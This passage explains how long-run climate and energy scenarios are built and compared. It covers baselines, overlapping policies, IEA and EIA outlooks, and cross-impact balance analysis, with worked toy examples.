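# Scenario-based evaluation of long-run climate and energy policy: how scenarios are built, searched and compared

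## What a scenario is and how it differs from extending a trend

Scenario analysis is a way to study how a system could develop when its course depends on choices people have not yet made. In climate and energy policy, analysts write several internally consistent accounts of how the economy, the energy system and emissions might change over the coming decades. They usually put numbers on these accounts with a computer model, then compare the results to see what difference a policy would make. Governments use scenarios to plan power grids and emission targets. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses them to connect policy decisions with warming in 2100. The obvious alternative is to extend a past trend, which is quicker, needs far less data and sometimes gives a better answer.

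### The terms

A *scenario* is an internally consistent description of how the future could unfold if stated assumptions hold. The assumptions might cover population, income, the cost of solar panels and the laws in force. A *forecast* is what someone expects to happen, and it can be checked against the outcome. *Trend extrapolation* extends a past pattern of growth or decline into the future without modelling its causes.

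"Projection" has no settled meaning. Paltsev (2016), in *Energy Scenarios*, cites a definition in which a prediction describes what will happen and a projection describes what could happen under some conditions, but then uses "outlook" and "forecast" as synonyms of "scenario". O'Mahony (2013), in *Integrated scenarios for energy*, uses "projection" only for the extension of past trends. The IPCC's *Mitigation scenarios relevant for policymaking* states that scenarios are not projections. The safest reading is the broadest, in which a projection is any number calculated for a future year under stated assumptions, whether those make up a whole scenario or only the assumption that a trend continues.

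A *baseline* is the scenario without the policy under study, and analysts measure the policy's effect against it. The IPCC (2014) calls baselines counterfactual constructions rather than predictions, which is easy to forget because the baseline often looks more like a forecast than any other line in the chart.

The International Energy Agency's *Global Energy and Climate Model* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of scenario. In an *exploratory scenario*, the modellers fix starting conditions and policies and see where they lead. In a *target-driven scenario*, which many authors call normative, they fix an outcome such as net-zero emissions and work out a way to reach it. The International Renewable Energy Agency's *Scenarios for the Energy Transition* (2020) calls this reasoning from the goal back to the present *backcasting*. A target-driven scenario can show that a route to the goal exists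 in the model, but it gives no evidence that anyone will take it.

Much of the long-run work uses an *integrated assessment model* (IAM), a computer model that links the economy, energy, land use and emissions over many decades. Brookings' *Why climate policy scenarios are important, how to use them* contrasts IAMs, which focus on the technologies needed to cut emissions, with economic models, which focus more on how households and firms change their behaviour.

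### From nuclear strategy to climate assessments

RAND, the American research institute, dates its early work on scenario analysis to the late 1950s and 1960s. Herman Kahn worked there on nuclear strategy, and many early scenarios traced how a crisis could escalate into war, a subject with few past cases to extrapolate from. In *The Use of Scenarios*, Kahn (1967) defined the scenario as an attempt to describe "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". He was criticising "carry-over" thinking, in which planners knew that 2000 would differ from 1965 but reasoned as though it would not.

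Critics objected that scenarios could be unrealistic enough to mislead. Kahn answered that scenarios are not meant to predict, and that the objection applies to particular scenarios, not to the method. This reply is incomplete, because he judged particular scenarios mainly by their plausibility but also warned analysts against considering only the most plausible ones, since history regularly produces implausible events.

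Shell brought the method into business planning. Pierre Wack, the economist who led the work, recalled in *Scenarios* (1985) that Shell's 1965 planning system looked six years ahead and suited a world that went on much as before. He began in France by combining uncertainty about how much natural gas there would be with uncertainty about whether the state would liberalise its oil market. The four resulting scenarios did not help anyone make decisions. His team made progress by separating what past events had already settled from what was still open. Wack gave the example of a monsoon on the upper Ganges. Once the rain has fallen, the flood at Benares some days later can be predicted. His team thought that oil demand, reserves and the interests of the producing governments made it similarly predictable that supply would tighten.

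In September 1972 the planners presented two families of scenarios to Shell's top managers. The first included a supply disruption in 1975, and the second showed how much luck the company would need to avoid one. The disruption came in the autumn of 1973. Even so, Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres had been acting on the scenarios.

Forty years later, Shell (2013) claimed that the 1973 crisis shocked the global economy but not Shell. This goes further than Wack's own account and blurs forecasting with the use of scenarios. Wack's team forecast the crisis by judging it inevitable, though they got the date wrong by two years, and used the scenarios to make managers take the forecast seriously. One scenario that matches events also proves little when a company writes so many. Harvard Business Review's *Living in the Futures* (2013) counts eight that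 Shell issued in 1973 alone.

*Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the scenario archives in Oxford, treats much of the story as myth-making by Wack and his followers. In this account, the oil exporters' group OPEC and the Club of Rome both argued that oil was a limited resource, and Shell used scenarios to respond with images of a future full of innovation. The episode is a reason for caution about scenarios supplied by an interested party.

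Climate assessments adopted scenarios with longer horizons. The IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* followed emissions to 2100 through several futures that its writers treated as equally plausible. O'Mahony stresses that these scenarios combined quantitative models with written storylines describing the social and economic changes behind the numbers. By its fifth assessment, the IPCC covered 900 mitigation scenarios.

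Analysts use scenarios for questions 25 to 75 years out partly because climate policy is meant to break past trends, which makes those trends a poor guide to its results. Paltsev points out that companies build power plants, transmission lines and gas terminals to last for decades, and that international climate agreements call for a fuel mix radically unlike the historical one. O'Mahony cites ignorance, surprise and volition as reasons the far future is indeterminate. Volition matters most for policy evaluation, because a forecast of emissions in 2060 has to include a guess about what governments will decide, while governments commission the analysis to help them make those decisions.

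A single best estimate of climate damage is also not enough to determine the right policy. Brookings reports that estimates of the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of CO2, range from below zero to thousands of US dollars.

### The two methods on one problem

An imaginary country emits 100 million tonnes of CO2 a year. Its emissions have fallen by 1% a year for fifteen years, and its government is considering its first carbon price, a charge per tonne of CO2. What effect would the charge have 25 years from now?

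Extending a trend requires only the emissions record. If emissions fall by 1% a year for 25 years, they reach 78 million tonnes. The analyst does not need to know why emissions fell, but must assume that the same causes will continue to reduce them at the same rate. This method cannot estimate the effect of a carbon price, because the calculation does not include one. The analyst could borrow a trend from a neighbouring country that charges for carbon, but would then be assuming that the two countries would respond alike. That is a claim about causes, and by making it the analyst has begun to write a scenario.

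A scenario modeller needs much more. The IEA's *About the Global Energy and Climate Model* lists the inputs to one large model: the historical stock, cost and performance of technologies, energy statistics, policies and regulations, and socio-economic drivers, with prices as both input and output. The modeller must also specify how these affect one another. Suppose that in the invented country coal plant closures explain the fifteen-year decline, and the last plant shuts in ten years. The baseline then flattens and ends at 85 million tonnes, above the extended trend. A second run, which adds the carbon price but keeps the same population, incomes and technology costs, ends at 50. The estimated effect of the policy is the difference between the two runs, 35 million tonnes. Subtracting 50 from the extrapolated 78 would give 28, which combines the effect of the policy with the effect of the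 coal closures ending.

The figure of 35 is no more reliable than the modeller's equation for how firms and households respond to a price. This country has never had such a price, so the equation comes from elsewhere. A modeller's ignorance of causes can go unnoticed in a parameter, whereas it is obvious when someone extends a trend.

### Growth of 25% a year, extended for 20 years

A hypothetical technology grows by 25% in its first year. If it keeps growing at that rate, it doubles about every three years and reaches about 87 times its starting size after 20 years.

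Two S-shaped curves can start the same way and end at very different levels. The standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, gives the size after *t* years as K / (1 + (K − 1) × q^t), where K is the ceiling and q sets the speed. First-year growth is exactly 25% if the ceiling is 20 and q is 15/19, or if the ceiling is 40 and q is 31/39.

| Year | Constant 25% growth | S-curve, ceiling 20 | S-curve, ceiling 40 |
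|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 3.05 | 2.93 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 87 | 17 | 29 |

After three years the curves lie within about 1% of one another, so a measurement error of 2% would hide the difference. After twenty years they differ by a factor of five. An analyst with three years of data cannot choose between them by fitting more carefully, because the early data contain almost no information about the ceiling. Estimating the ceiling requires causal claims from outside the series, about how many buildings have suitable roofs, how much electricity people will want, and how much variable power a grid can carry.

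Extending the trend in wind and solar power leads to the same problem. Raimi, Joiner and colleagues (2026) found in *Global Energy Outlook 2026* that world generation from the two grew by more than 18% a year from 2014 to 2024. If growth continued at 18% a year until 2050, generation would rise about 74-fold. Wind and solar supplied nearly 15% of the world's electricity in 2024, so by 2050 they would produce roughly eleven times all the electricity the world generated in 2024. Growth is far slower in every scenario in the comparison. It averages 9% a year to 2050 in the most bullish, about a ninefold rise, and 5% in the most cautious, less than a fourfold rise.

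Growth must eventually slow because output has a ceiling, but knowing this is not enough to predict when. Raimi and colleagues suspect that many of the scenario teams assume it will slow too early, since output still grew by 16% in 2024.

### Where extrapolation wins and where it fails

Extrapolation is hard to beat over short horizons. In the toy example, any of the three curves would have been adequate for a three-year plan, and the simplest needed only one number. Extrapolation also works well when the causes are stable or the quantity is large and slow to change, like world energy demand but unlike oil prices. Wack, a critic of forecasting, acknowledged that forecasts worked reasonably well in the 1950s and 1960s and are accurate more often than not. Some technology costs fall by a fairly steady percentage each time cumulative production doubles, and an analyst who extends that trend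 may predict them better than one who defers to more cautious experts.

A scenario can also project slower change than an extended trend would. In its Current Policies Scenario, the IEA deliberately assumes that uptake of new technologies is slower than recent rates. Its *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025) warns that "business as usual" is a misleading name for such a scenario when rapid change is already the norm.

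Extrapolation fails when the causes behind a trend change. The change can be gradual, as with saturation, or more abrupt, as with a policy reversal. New Energy World, an energy trade magazine, reported that policy changes had cut the US renewables capacity projected for 2035 by 30% from one World Energy Outlook to the next, in a scenario based on governments' stated policies. An extended growth curve for US wind and solar would not have reflected those changes until installations slowed.

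Neither extrapolated trends nor scenarios predict shocks, but scenario builders can impose a shock and recalculate, which extrapolation does not allow. The outlooks that Raimi and colleagues compared went to press before the 2026 conflict in the Middle East. The conflict restricted shipments through the Strait of Hormuz and set off what the IEA calls the "largest energy shock in history", as Evans (2026), in *IEA*, reported for the website Carbon Brief. The IEA added a Low Hormuz Case to its 2026 Outlook to examine how the energy world could manage without supplies through the strait.

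### "If A, then B"

A scenario yields a conditional statement, such as that emissions in 2050 will reach a certain level if governments adopt certain policies and population and costs develop as assumed. The statement can be sound even if those conditions are never met. When actual emissions differ from an old scenario, a reviewer therefore has to check whether its conditions held. If governments repealed the policies, for example, the statement was never tested. If the conditions held and emissions still differed, the model was wrong.

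Some assumptions are the same in every scenario in a set, and readers rarely notice them. The IEA assumes in all its 2026 scenarios that limits on Gulf exports ease as 2027 begins and that ships pass freely by the end of that year. Because this assumption never varies, comparing the scenarios cannot show how much the results depend on it, so a separate Low Hormuz Case was needed to find out.

Publishers insist that their scenarios are conditional. The IEA states that none of its individual scenarios "should be regarded as a forecast", and gives government decisions as a critical reason why their outcomes differ. Its modellers also do not try to anticipate breakthroughs such as nuclear fusion, which a forecaster would have to weigh. Declining to forecast is reasonable, but it is also convenient for publishers because they cannot be faulted for an inaccurate forecast.

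Readers still use the numbers as forecasts. New Energy World contrasted the Current Policies Scenario with "previous IEA forecasts". *The return of realism in global oil forecasts*, from the National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank, refers to scenarios that "underpinned IEA forecasts". The Institute for Energy Research, an American advocacy group, complained that the Announced Pledges Scenario had produced "unrealistic forecasts", including a peak in oil demand before 2030. That scenario assumed that every government would meet every pledge in full and on time. Critics can fairly call the assumption unrealistic, but that does not show that the IEA expected the result.

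Careful writers, as well as hostile readers, sometimes leave out the assumptions on which a scenario's results depend. Evans sets out each scenario's assumptions carefully, but also reports that the world is "on course" for at least 2.4 °C of warming, a figure that depends on which policies the modellers assumed governments would keep.

Better wording fixes part of this. The Institute for Energy Research writes that in the Current Policies Scenario the IEA "expects" oil demand to reach 113 million barrels a day by 2050. A faithful version would be "If governments add nothing to the energy policies already in force, and new technologies spread more slowly than they recently have, oil demand reaches 113 million barrels a day by 2050." This longer sentence lets a reader dispute either condition.

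Someone who must act on the number, such as a company deciding whether to build an oil terminal, needs to know how likely A is, and a conditional statement does not include that likelihood. O'Mahony argues against attaching probabilities to scenarios, saying they draw attention back to a single likely future. But without them, readers will make up their own odds, and a reader with no other guide will probably settle on whichever scenario is in the middle.

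## Setting the policy question and the baseline

A policy's measured effect is the difference between a run with the policy and the baseline, so it depends heavily on the choice of baseline. Anything the two runs share cancels out, and any difference between them counts as the policy's effect, even if it is unrelated to the policy.

A modeller needs a policy question that names the measure, the alternative, the place, the outcome and the year. "Would a carbon price work?" is too vague. A usable question is "How much lower would national CO2 emissions be in 2050 if parliament passed a charge of $50 a tonne in 2028 than if it passed nothing and let existing laws expire on schedule?" The case in which parliament passes nothing is the baseline, which policy documents often omit.

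### One policy case, two baselines

Suppose, using invented figures, that a group of countries would emit 28 billion tonnes (Gt) of CO2 in 2050 under a proposed cap on emissions. The cap saves 12 Gt against a baseline of 40 Gt, but only 4 Gt against a baseline of 32 Gt. If it costs $240 billion that year, each tonne saved costs $20 under the higher baseline and $60 under the lower one. A government willing to pay up to $40 a tonne would therefore accept the cap if its analysts used the higher baseline and reject it if they used the lower one.

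Two competent teams can arrive at 40 and 32 even if they agree about how the economy works. For example, a law might tighten a car standard by 3% a year until 2030 and not mention later years. One team might hold the standard at its 2030 level, while the other assumes that governments will keep tightening it at the same pace. By 2050, the second team's new cars would burn 46% less fuel than the first team's.

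The right baseline depends on the question. If the government wants to know what it would gain by extending the standard, it needs the first baseline, because the second already includes the extension and would show no gain. If it wants to know how much a new cap would add to what it is likely to do anyway, the second is closer to what it needs.

The policy case stays at 28 Gt under both baselines only because a cap fixes the level of emissions. A carbon price fixes the cost of emitting, so emissions under a price depend on the baseline. A price that cuts emissions from 40 Gt to 28 Gt might cut them from 32 Gt to 24 Gt, a reduction of 8 Gt. An analyst who subtracts this 24 Gt from the other team's baseline of 40 Gt gets a reduction of 16 Gt, which is wrong under either set of assumptions. This mistake is easy to make when the policy run comes from one publication and the baseline from another.

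### Policies that overlap

A policy's estimated effect also depends on which other policies are in the baseline. In another invented example, a carbon price alone cuts emissions by 6 Gt, a clean-power mandate alone cuts them by 5 Gt, and the two together cut them by 8 Gt. The combined cut is smaller than the 11 Gt sum because both policies would close some of the same coal plants. The mandate therefore adds 5 Gt of cuts if the analyst introduces it first, but only 2 Gt if the carbon price is already in the baseline.

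A government that already has the price and is considering the mandate should value the mandate at 2. A government that has both, and expects a court to strike down the price, should value the mandate at 5, because that is the saving that would remain.

Sometimes a report has to divide the 8 Gt between the two policies. One method, the Shapley value, averages each policy's contribution over every order in which the policies could be added, which gives the mandate 3.5 Gt and the price 4.5 Gt. These shares add up to 8 Gt, but adding or dropping the mandate would not change the total by 3.5 Gt. The method also needs a run for every combination of policies, so ten policies take 1,024 runs.

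Some pairs of policies reinforce each other. A rule that promotes electric cars saves more CO2 if another rule has already cut emissions from the power plants that charge them.

### A baseline of existing law: the Annual Energy Outlook

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, used to call its central projection the Reference case. Its *Annual Energy Outlook 2026* renames it the Counterfactual Baseline. The projection runs to 2050 under the laws and regulations in force in December 2025. The EIA describes it as an experimental control and says readers should not regard it as the most likely case.

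Ten side cases each change part of the baseline. One removes the federal fuel-economy and tailpipe standards for cars and trucks from model year 2027 onwards. Another removes the 2024 rule limiting CO2 from new gas-fired power plants and existing fossil-fuelled ones. A third removes both sets of rules. An analyst needs these three runs and the baseline to find out whether the vehicle and power-plant rules overlap or reinforce each other.

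The savings listed for individual policies can add up to more or less than the policies save together, depending on the baseline. In the invented example above, the mandate and the price together save 8 Gt. If the baseline contains both policies, removing the mandate loses 2 Gt of that saving and removing the price loses 3 Gt, which add up to 5 Gt. If the baseline contains neither, the mandate alone saves 5 Gt and the price alone saves 6 Gt, which add up to 11 Gt.

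Without the vehicle rules, electric vehicles make up about 18% of US cars and other light vehicles on the road in 2050, instead of about 40–46%. The zero-emission share of freight trucks is about 5% instead of 21–24%, and the country uses 3 million more barrels of liquid fuel a day than in the baseline.

The vehicle rules affect more than road transport. In the case without them, electricity sales in 2050 are 9% lower than in the baseline, and exports of liquefied natural gas are 21% higher. Refiners process about 1.1 million more barrels of crude a day, and exports of refined products are about 1.7 million barrels a day lower. Some of the extra fuel that Americans burn would otherwise have been exported, so the net increase in world fuel use depends on whether and how foreign buyers replace it. Studies of US and world emissions could therefore report different effects from the same two runs.

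The year chosen for measuring a policy's effects also matters. In most of the EIA's cases, electric vehicles reach half of light-vehicle sales by 2032 but still make up no more than 46% of the vehicles on the road in 2050, because people keep their cars for a long time. The same rules would look much weaker if measured in 2035 than in 2050.

The EIA's comparison isolates the effect of the tailpipe standards about as well as such comparisons can, but it still depends on judgement. To remove the standards, the modellers also had to change their assumptions about which vehicles manufacturers would offer and how fast charging stations would spread. The estimated effect therefore includes the EIA's view of how companies would react to the standards' removal.

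The two runs also have to assume the same economic growth. The EIA's baseline assumes growth of 1.7% a year, and its high-growth case assumes 2.2%. By 2050 that difference makes the economy about 13% larger in the high-growth case, which could hide a sizeable policy effect if the two runs used different rates. The EIA notes that changes in population and growth can easily outweigh significant changes in fuel mix or technology.

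### Five answers to "what counts as policy": the World Energy Outlook

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* has no official baseline, so readers choose which of its runs to measure the others against. All the runs start from the same data and use the same population and economic growth. The table shows the IEA's three main scenarios and the two cases it added this year because of the conflict in the Middle East.

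| Scenario or case | What counts as policy | Cut-off date and expiring measures | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current Policies | Measures firmly in place | August 2026; no further action after a measure expires | Warming of about 2.9 °C |
| Stated Policies | Also concrete proposals and official strategies, but not aspirational goals | August 2026; expiring measures continue at a similar pace | Warming of about 2.5 °C; oil demand just over 101 million barrels a day in 2035 |
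| Net Zero Emissions by 2050 | Whatever the goal requires | None, since the modellers work back from the goal | Warming peaks just below 1.7 °C and returns below 1.5 °C by 2100 |
| Additional Response | Also intentions voiced in speeches and public statements | No separate rule | Oil demand of 97 million barrels a day in 2035 and 85 million in 2050 |
| Low Hormuz | The case tests a loss of supply routes | No separate rule | Need for oil through the strait falls from 20 million barrels a day to under 2 million by 2035 |

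The Hormuz figures come from Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the IEA's press release. The summary does not name the case, but its description of prolonged risks to shipping fits only Low Hormuz. It also gives a single range of 2.5–2.9 °C for current and stated policies, of which 2.9 °C must belong to Current Policies. The lower end is slightly above the "at least 2.4 °C" that Evans reports.

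The IEA left out its Announced Pledges Scenario this year. It kept a target-driven scenario, first published in 2025, in which everyone has electricity by 2035 and clean cooking by 2040.

The Net Zero scenario is built to reach a target, so the difference between it and Stated Policies shows the gap left to close, not the effect of any particular law. It therefore cannot serve as the policy run in a comparison like the EIA's. The gap is also becoming harder to close. Since the 2025 edition, the scenario has included several decades of warming above 1.5 °C, and it relies on widespread CO2 removal using technologies not yet proven at large scale.

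The cut-off date strongly affected the IEA's main scenarios in 2026. According to Evans, they changed little from the year before, despite the Hormuz crisis. The IEA explains that most countries had been busy with the immediate emergency and had not yet written the longer-term policies that would qualify for inclusion. The small change therefore doesn't show that the crisis will have little lasting effect. Scenarios that include only formally documented policies will always lag behind a shock. The IEA gets around its own rule with the Additional Response Case, which models what would happen if governments did what they have hinted at.

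Even in Current Policies, the IEA goes beyond laws to include some recent changes in behaviour, such as rising purchases of electric cars and rooftop solar panels, and the loosening of operating limits on coal plants in some countries. Stated Policies includes more of the official response to the conflict, such as new renewable power targets in Indonesia, Korea and Thailand and biofuel measures in Brazil.

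This makes the Additional Response Case easy to misread. A Reuters report, published in The Jerusalem Post as *Iran war could slash global oil demand by over 4% by 2035*, gives the difference from Stated Policies as 4.4 million barrels a day, a little over 4% of 101 million. Both runs include the war, so this difference is the effect of a stronger government response compared with a weaker one. Measuring the effect of the war would require a run without it.

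The same article reports that electric vehicles alone would displace more than 11 million barrels a day in the Additional Response Case. That is more than the entire 4.4 million difference, so the 11 million must be measured against a different baseline, presumably a world in which those drivers burn oil. Most of the electric vehicles are probably on the road in Stated Policies too, so attributing the 11 million to the crisis response would exaggerate its effect several times over.

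Some results barely depend on the choice among exploratory scenarios. Headwaters Wire reports that electricity's share of final energy use (the energy that reaches consumers) rises from about 23% today to nearly 30% by 2035 in all of them. The choice of baseline may therefore matter little to a grid planner whose decision depends on that share.

### The return of the Current Policies Scenario

The IEA dropped the Current Policies Scenario in 2020, saying that such a future was hard to imagine in the circumstances, and brought it back in the 2025 Outlook. Evans ties its return to heavy pressure from the United States, which supplies 14% of the agency's budget. Some Republicans had complained that the IEA discouraged investment in fossil fuels by projecting that demand would peak early. According to Axios' *Influential study sees momentum ebbing on cutting global CO2 emissions* (2025), the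 US was also threatening to leave the agency, and OPEC claimed validation as soon as the Outlook appeared.

In the 2025 Current Policies Scenario, oil demand in 2050 is 11% higher than when the scenario was published and gas demand is 31% higher, while coal demand falls by a fifth. Warming reaches 2.9 °C by 2100 and is still rising. In the Stated Policies Scenario, coal demand is already at or near its peak, oil demand peaks around 2030 and gas demand by 2035, and warming reaches 2.5 °C.

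The NCEA, the think tank that had campaigned for the return of the Current Policies scenario, argues that every scenario in the previous editions assumed governments would carry out their energy-transition plans in whole or in part. It says no scenario showed the path the world was actually on, so policymakers had no baseline for judging what the plans would achieve. Governments have since cut subsidies for electric cars and pushed back bans on petrol engines. Investors could also lose money if they rely on an early peak in demand. The NCEA estimates that if Current Policies turns out about right, the world would need to spend an extra $750 billion on oil and gas exploration over the coming decade.

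Evans, by contrast, argues that Current Policies describes a world in which governments abandon their stated plans. In the 2025 edition, Japan and South Korea fail to carry out their national electricity plans, EU countries miss their dates for ending coal power, and Brazil, Turkey and India never start their planned emissions trading. Electric cars never exceed their current low share of sales in India or the US. Ember, a climate think tank quoted by Axios, called even Stated Policies a floor because it leaves out exponential change in the adoption of new technology.

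The NCEA has the stronger argument on whether the IEA should publish a Current Policies Scenario. A parliament that wants to know what its planned law would add needs a model run without that law, and for five years the IEA did not publish one. The EIA's baseline is such a run, and it is useful even to people who don't expect it to come true. Evans is right that governments are unlikely to stop making policy, but that is only a reason not to read the scenario as a prediction.

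The NCEA calls the Current Policies scenario closer to reality, citing the fossil share of world energy, which fell slowly from 87% in 2010 to 80.6% in 2024. But that record does not favour Current Policies over Stated Policies. A comparison by the International Energy Forum (IEF, 2026) found that oil, gas and coal still supply more than two-thirds of the world's energy in 2035 in every IEA and OPEC scenario, so a high share today is compatible with all of them.

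A more serious problem with using Current Policies as a control is that the IEA changes three things at once between it and Stated Policies: the list of policies, the treatment of measures that expire, and the speed at which new technologies spread. The 0.4 °C difference between 2.9 and 2.5 °C therefore doesn't measure the effect of governments' stated plans alone, because some of it comes from the modellers' more cautious view of technology in Current Policies. One more run, with the policies of Current Policies and the technology assumptions of Stated Policies, would show how much of the difference comes from technology.

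A baseline that freezes current law can overstate climate action, because governments sometimes repeal policies. Both sides overlook this when they treat such a baseline as the low end. A 2025 law ended US tax credits for clean vehicles early, and every case in the EIA's 2026 Outlook includes that change. A baseline frozen before the law passed would have kept the credits and shown more electric cars than a realistic one. The EIA's current baseline is in a similar position because it includes the tailpipe standards, and oil use is higher in the side case without them.

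### Measuring national pledges

The United Nations Environment Programme's (UNEP) *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) estimates how much the world would warm if governments met their climate pledges in full, which neither of the IEA's exploratory scenarios assumes. Warming this century would reach 2.3–2.5 °C if countries fully implemented their Nationally Determined Contributions, the pledges they make under the Paris Agreement, and 2.8 °C under current policies. The previous year's report estimated 2.6–2.8 °C and 3.1 °C, respectively.

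Projected warming under the pledges fell by 0.3 °C in a year, but so did projected warming under current policies. The warming that countries would avoid by keeping their pledges was 0.3–0.5 °C in both reports, so the fall under the pledges does not by itself show that governments had promised much more. UNEP attributes 0.1 °C of the improvement to changes in method, expects the US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1 °C, and concludes that the new pledges made little difference.

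UNEP's 2.8 °C and the IEA's 2.9 °C from the same year are both labelled "current policies". Their closeness is somewhat reassuring, but the shared label does not guarantee that the two bodies included the same measures or treated expiring ones the same way. Anyone combining a pledge figure from one with a baseline from the other should check those rules first, for the same reason that 40 minus 24 gave a wrong answer above.

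Some emissions pledges also depend on a baseline, because governments promise a percentage cut below "business as usual". If a country pledges to be 20% below business as usual in 2035, a projection of 500 million tonnes allows it to emit 400 million, while a projection of 600 million allows 480 million. The same officials often produce both the projection and the pledge, so they have a reason to choose the higher projection.

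UNEP measures the required emissions cuts against a past year. Annual emissions in 2035 would have to be 35% below their 2019 level to fit a 2 °C pathway, and 55% below for 1.5 °C. Emissions in a past year are much harder to inflate than a projected baseline. But cuts from a past year are a poor measure of effort, because they include changes that would have happened anyway. A country can meet such a target without passing a law if its old coal plants are closing because of cost, and a fast-growing country can miss it despite passing several laws.

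## Building a scenario, from storyline to model run

The choices modellers make before they run a model largely determine whether officials project emissions of 500 or 600 million tonnes for 2035. Modellers choose the drivers, write a storyline about how those drivers develop, check that it is internally consistent, and translate it into figures for population, income and technology. Then they run the model and adjust the output to match historical data.

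Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues (2020), in *Socio-technical energy scenarios*, compared 16 energy studies that combined storylines with models. Several started with a storyline and then modelled it, an approach researchers call "story and simulation". In a British study, researchers instead started from possible patterns of energy demand and considered what kind of society could produce each. Guides often recommend revising the storyline after seeing the model's results, but few teams do. Without this revision, the results can contradict the storyline, for instance by showing heavy coal use in a society described as green.

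### Choosing the drivers

A driver is anything that could push energy use or emissions up or down, from birth rates to the public's view of pipelines. Lists of drivers get long quickly. In *Rethinking Economic Energy Policy Research*, Hoffart, Schmitt and Roos (2021) studied the conditions under which Germany could adapt its gas network to hydrogen and carbon capture by 2035. They listed 111 factors, merged them into 52, and scored how strongly each one influenced every other, from 0 for no influence to 3 for a strong, direct one. This took 2,652 judgements. They then totalled each factor's influence on the others and the others' influence on it, and used these totals to select 23 key factors.

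Factors that score high on both totals matter most, because a change in one of them spreads through the system and then affects that factor again. A factor that influences the others but barely responds to them, as the world gas price might in a single country, is easier to treat as an outside condition.

The scores rank only the factors on the list, so a factor missed during brainstorming stays out of the analysis. Hoffart and her co-authors asked colleagues from law, engineering and the social sciences to look for missing factors, a precaution that takes little effort.

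The team next gave each of the 23 factors four or five possible futures, 100 in all. Picking one future per factor gives about 420 trillion combinations, most of which make no sense. The researchers scored pairs of futures from 1 (highly inconsistent) to 5 (highly consistent), kept the consistent combinations and grouped them into six scenarios. In one, the government pushes hard for a low-carbon economy, the fossil fuel lobby resists, and little changes. In another, firms and citizens make the effort but politicians don't, and the result is similarly poor.

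Hoffart and colleagues concluded that the availability of technology mattered less than whether these groups worked toward the same goals. That may be true, but they chose their factors to study political feasibility, which made this conclusion likely.

### Checking that the storyline holds together

Most teams have written their storylines by discussing trends in a group until a few coherent pictures emerge. This is quick and draws on what participants know, but outsiders cannot check why the group thought the parts belonged together. Critics have also pointed out that the procedure looks simple compared with the models it feeds, even though societies are at least as hard to analyse as energy systems.

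Cross-impact balance analysis (CIB), introduced in 2006, makes these judgements explicit. Its inventor, Weimer-Jehle, writes in *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (2023) that it suits systems too complex to reason through unaided but too loosely understood for a credible mathematical simulation. The analyst usually lists 10 to 20 factors, with two to four possible futures for each. Experts then score how each future of one factor affects each future of another, from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes).

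A storyline picks one future for every factor. To test it, the analyst takes each factor in turn and, for each of its possible futures, adds up the scores that future receives from the rest of the storyline. The storyline is consistent if, for every factor, the future it picks has a total at least as high as any alternative's.

Two factors with two futures each are enough to show the calculation. Suppose that climate policy can be strict or weak, and that electricity can come mostly from clean sources or mostly from coal. The scores are invented:

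- Strict policy gives clean power +2 and coal −2.
- Weak policy gives clean power −1 and coal +1.
- Clean power gives strict policy +1 and weak policy −1, because clean-energy firms lobby for it.
- Coal power gives strict policy −2 and weak policy +2, because coal firms lobby against it.

| Storyline | Score of the chosen policy (alternative) | Score of the chosen power source (alternative) | Consistent? |
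|---|---|---|---|
| Strict policy, clean power | +1 (−1) | +2 (−2) | Yes |
| Strict policy, coal power | −2 (+2) | −2 (+2) | No |
| Weak policy, clean power | −1 (+1) | −1 (+1) | No |
| Weak policy, coal power | +2 (−2) | +1 (−1) | Yes |

The two consistent storylines reinforce themselves, one towards clean power and the other towards coal. Another expert might think smog from coal would make voters demand strict policy, and so change the last pair of scores to +1 for strict policy and −1 for weak. Weak policy with coal power would then fail the test, leaving strict policy with clean power as the only consistent storyline. Whether the study includes a coal future therefore depends on a single disputed judgement.

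In real applications the scores from many factors add up, so a single score is less decisive. A computer checks every combination. Weimer-Jehle's teaching example has 486 possible storylines, of which 10 are consistent. A German study in the 2020 review worked with 1,725 storylines, far more than a group could write by discussion, and examined four in detail.

CIB is still subjective. Weimer-Jehle notes, among other limits, that it studies people's mental models of reality and assumes stable trends. It also needs a lot of expert time. Its main advantage over workshop minutes is that a critic can find the score they disagree with, change it and run the test again.

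### Testing an older set of climate storylines

In *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, Schweizer and Kriegler (2012) used CIB to check the storylines of the IPCC's *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES), which were supposed to be equally plausible. The four main storylines varied widely in internal consistency. CIB can also build every combination of the same factors, including those the IPCC's writers had missed or left out. These combinations showed that SRES contained too few futures with very carbon-intensive development.

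Schweizer described an earlier version of the analysis in more detail in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*. Some highly carbon-intensive futures stayed perfectly consistent when the scores changed, and their emissions could have exceeded any in the SRES. The storylines with the lowest emissions became much more consistent when the scores gave global environmental policy a stronger influence on the energy system. This makes sense because the SRES deliberately left out new climate policy, so a clean energy system had to emerge without it.

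Schweizer thought that the fast growth of world emissions in the 2000s supported the finding, but a few years of growth are weak evidence about a century. A consistency score is also not a probability, so a fully consistent future can still be unlikely. The study does show that the group discussions behind the SRES missed a kind of future that follows from ordinary judgements about how the drivers interact. In *Telling better stories*, Kemp-Benedict (2012) commented that the method should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios.

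### From storyline to numbers: the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

Most climate researchers now use storylines called the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), which describe five ways societies could develop during this century. Their designers built them around how hard it would be for a society to cut its emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to warming.

| Storyline | Cutting emissions | Adapting to warming | World population in 2100 | Income per person in 2100 |
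|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSP1, sustainability | Easier | Easier | 6.9 billion | $80,000 |
| SSP2, middle of the road | Medium | Medium | 9.0 billion | $60,000 |
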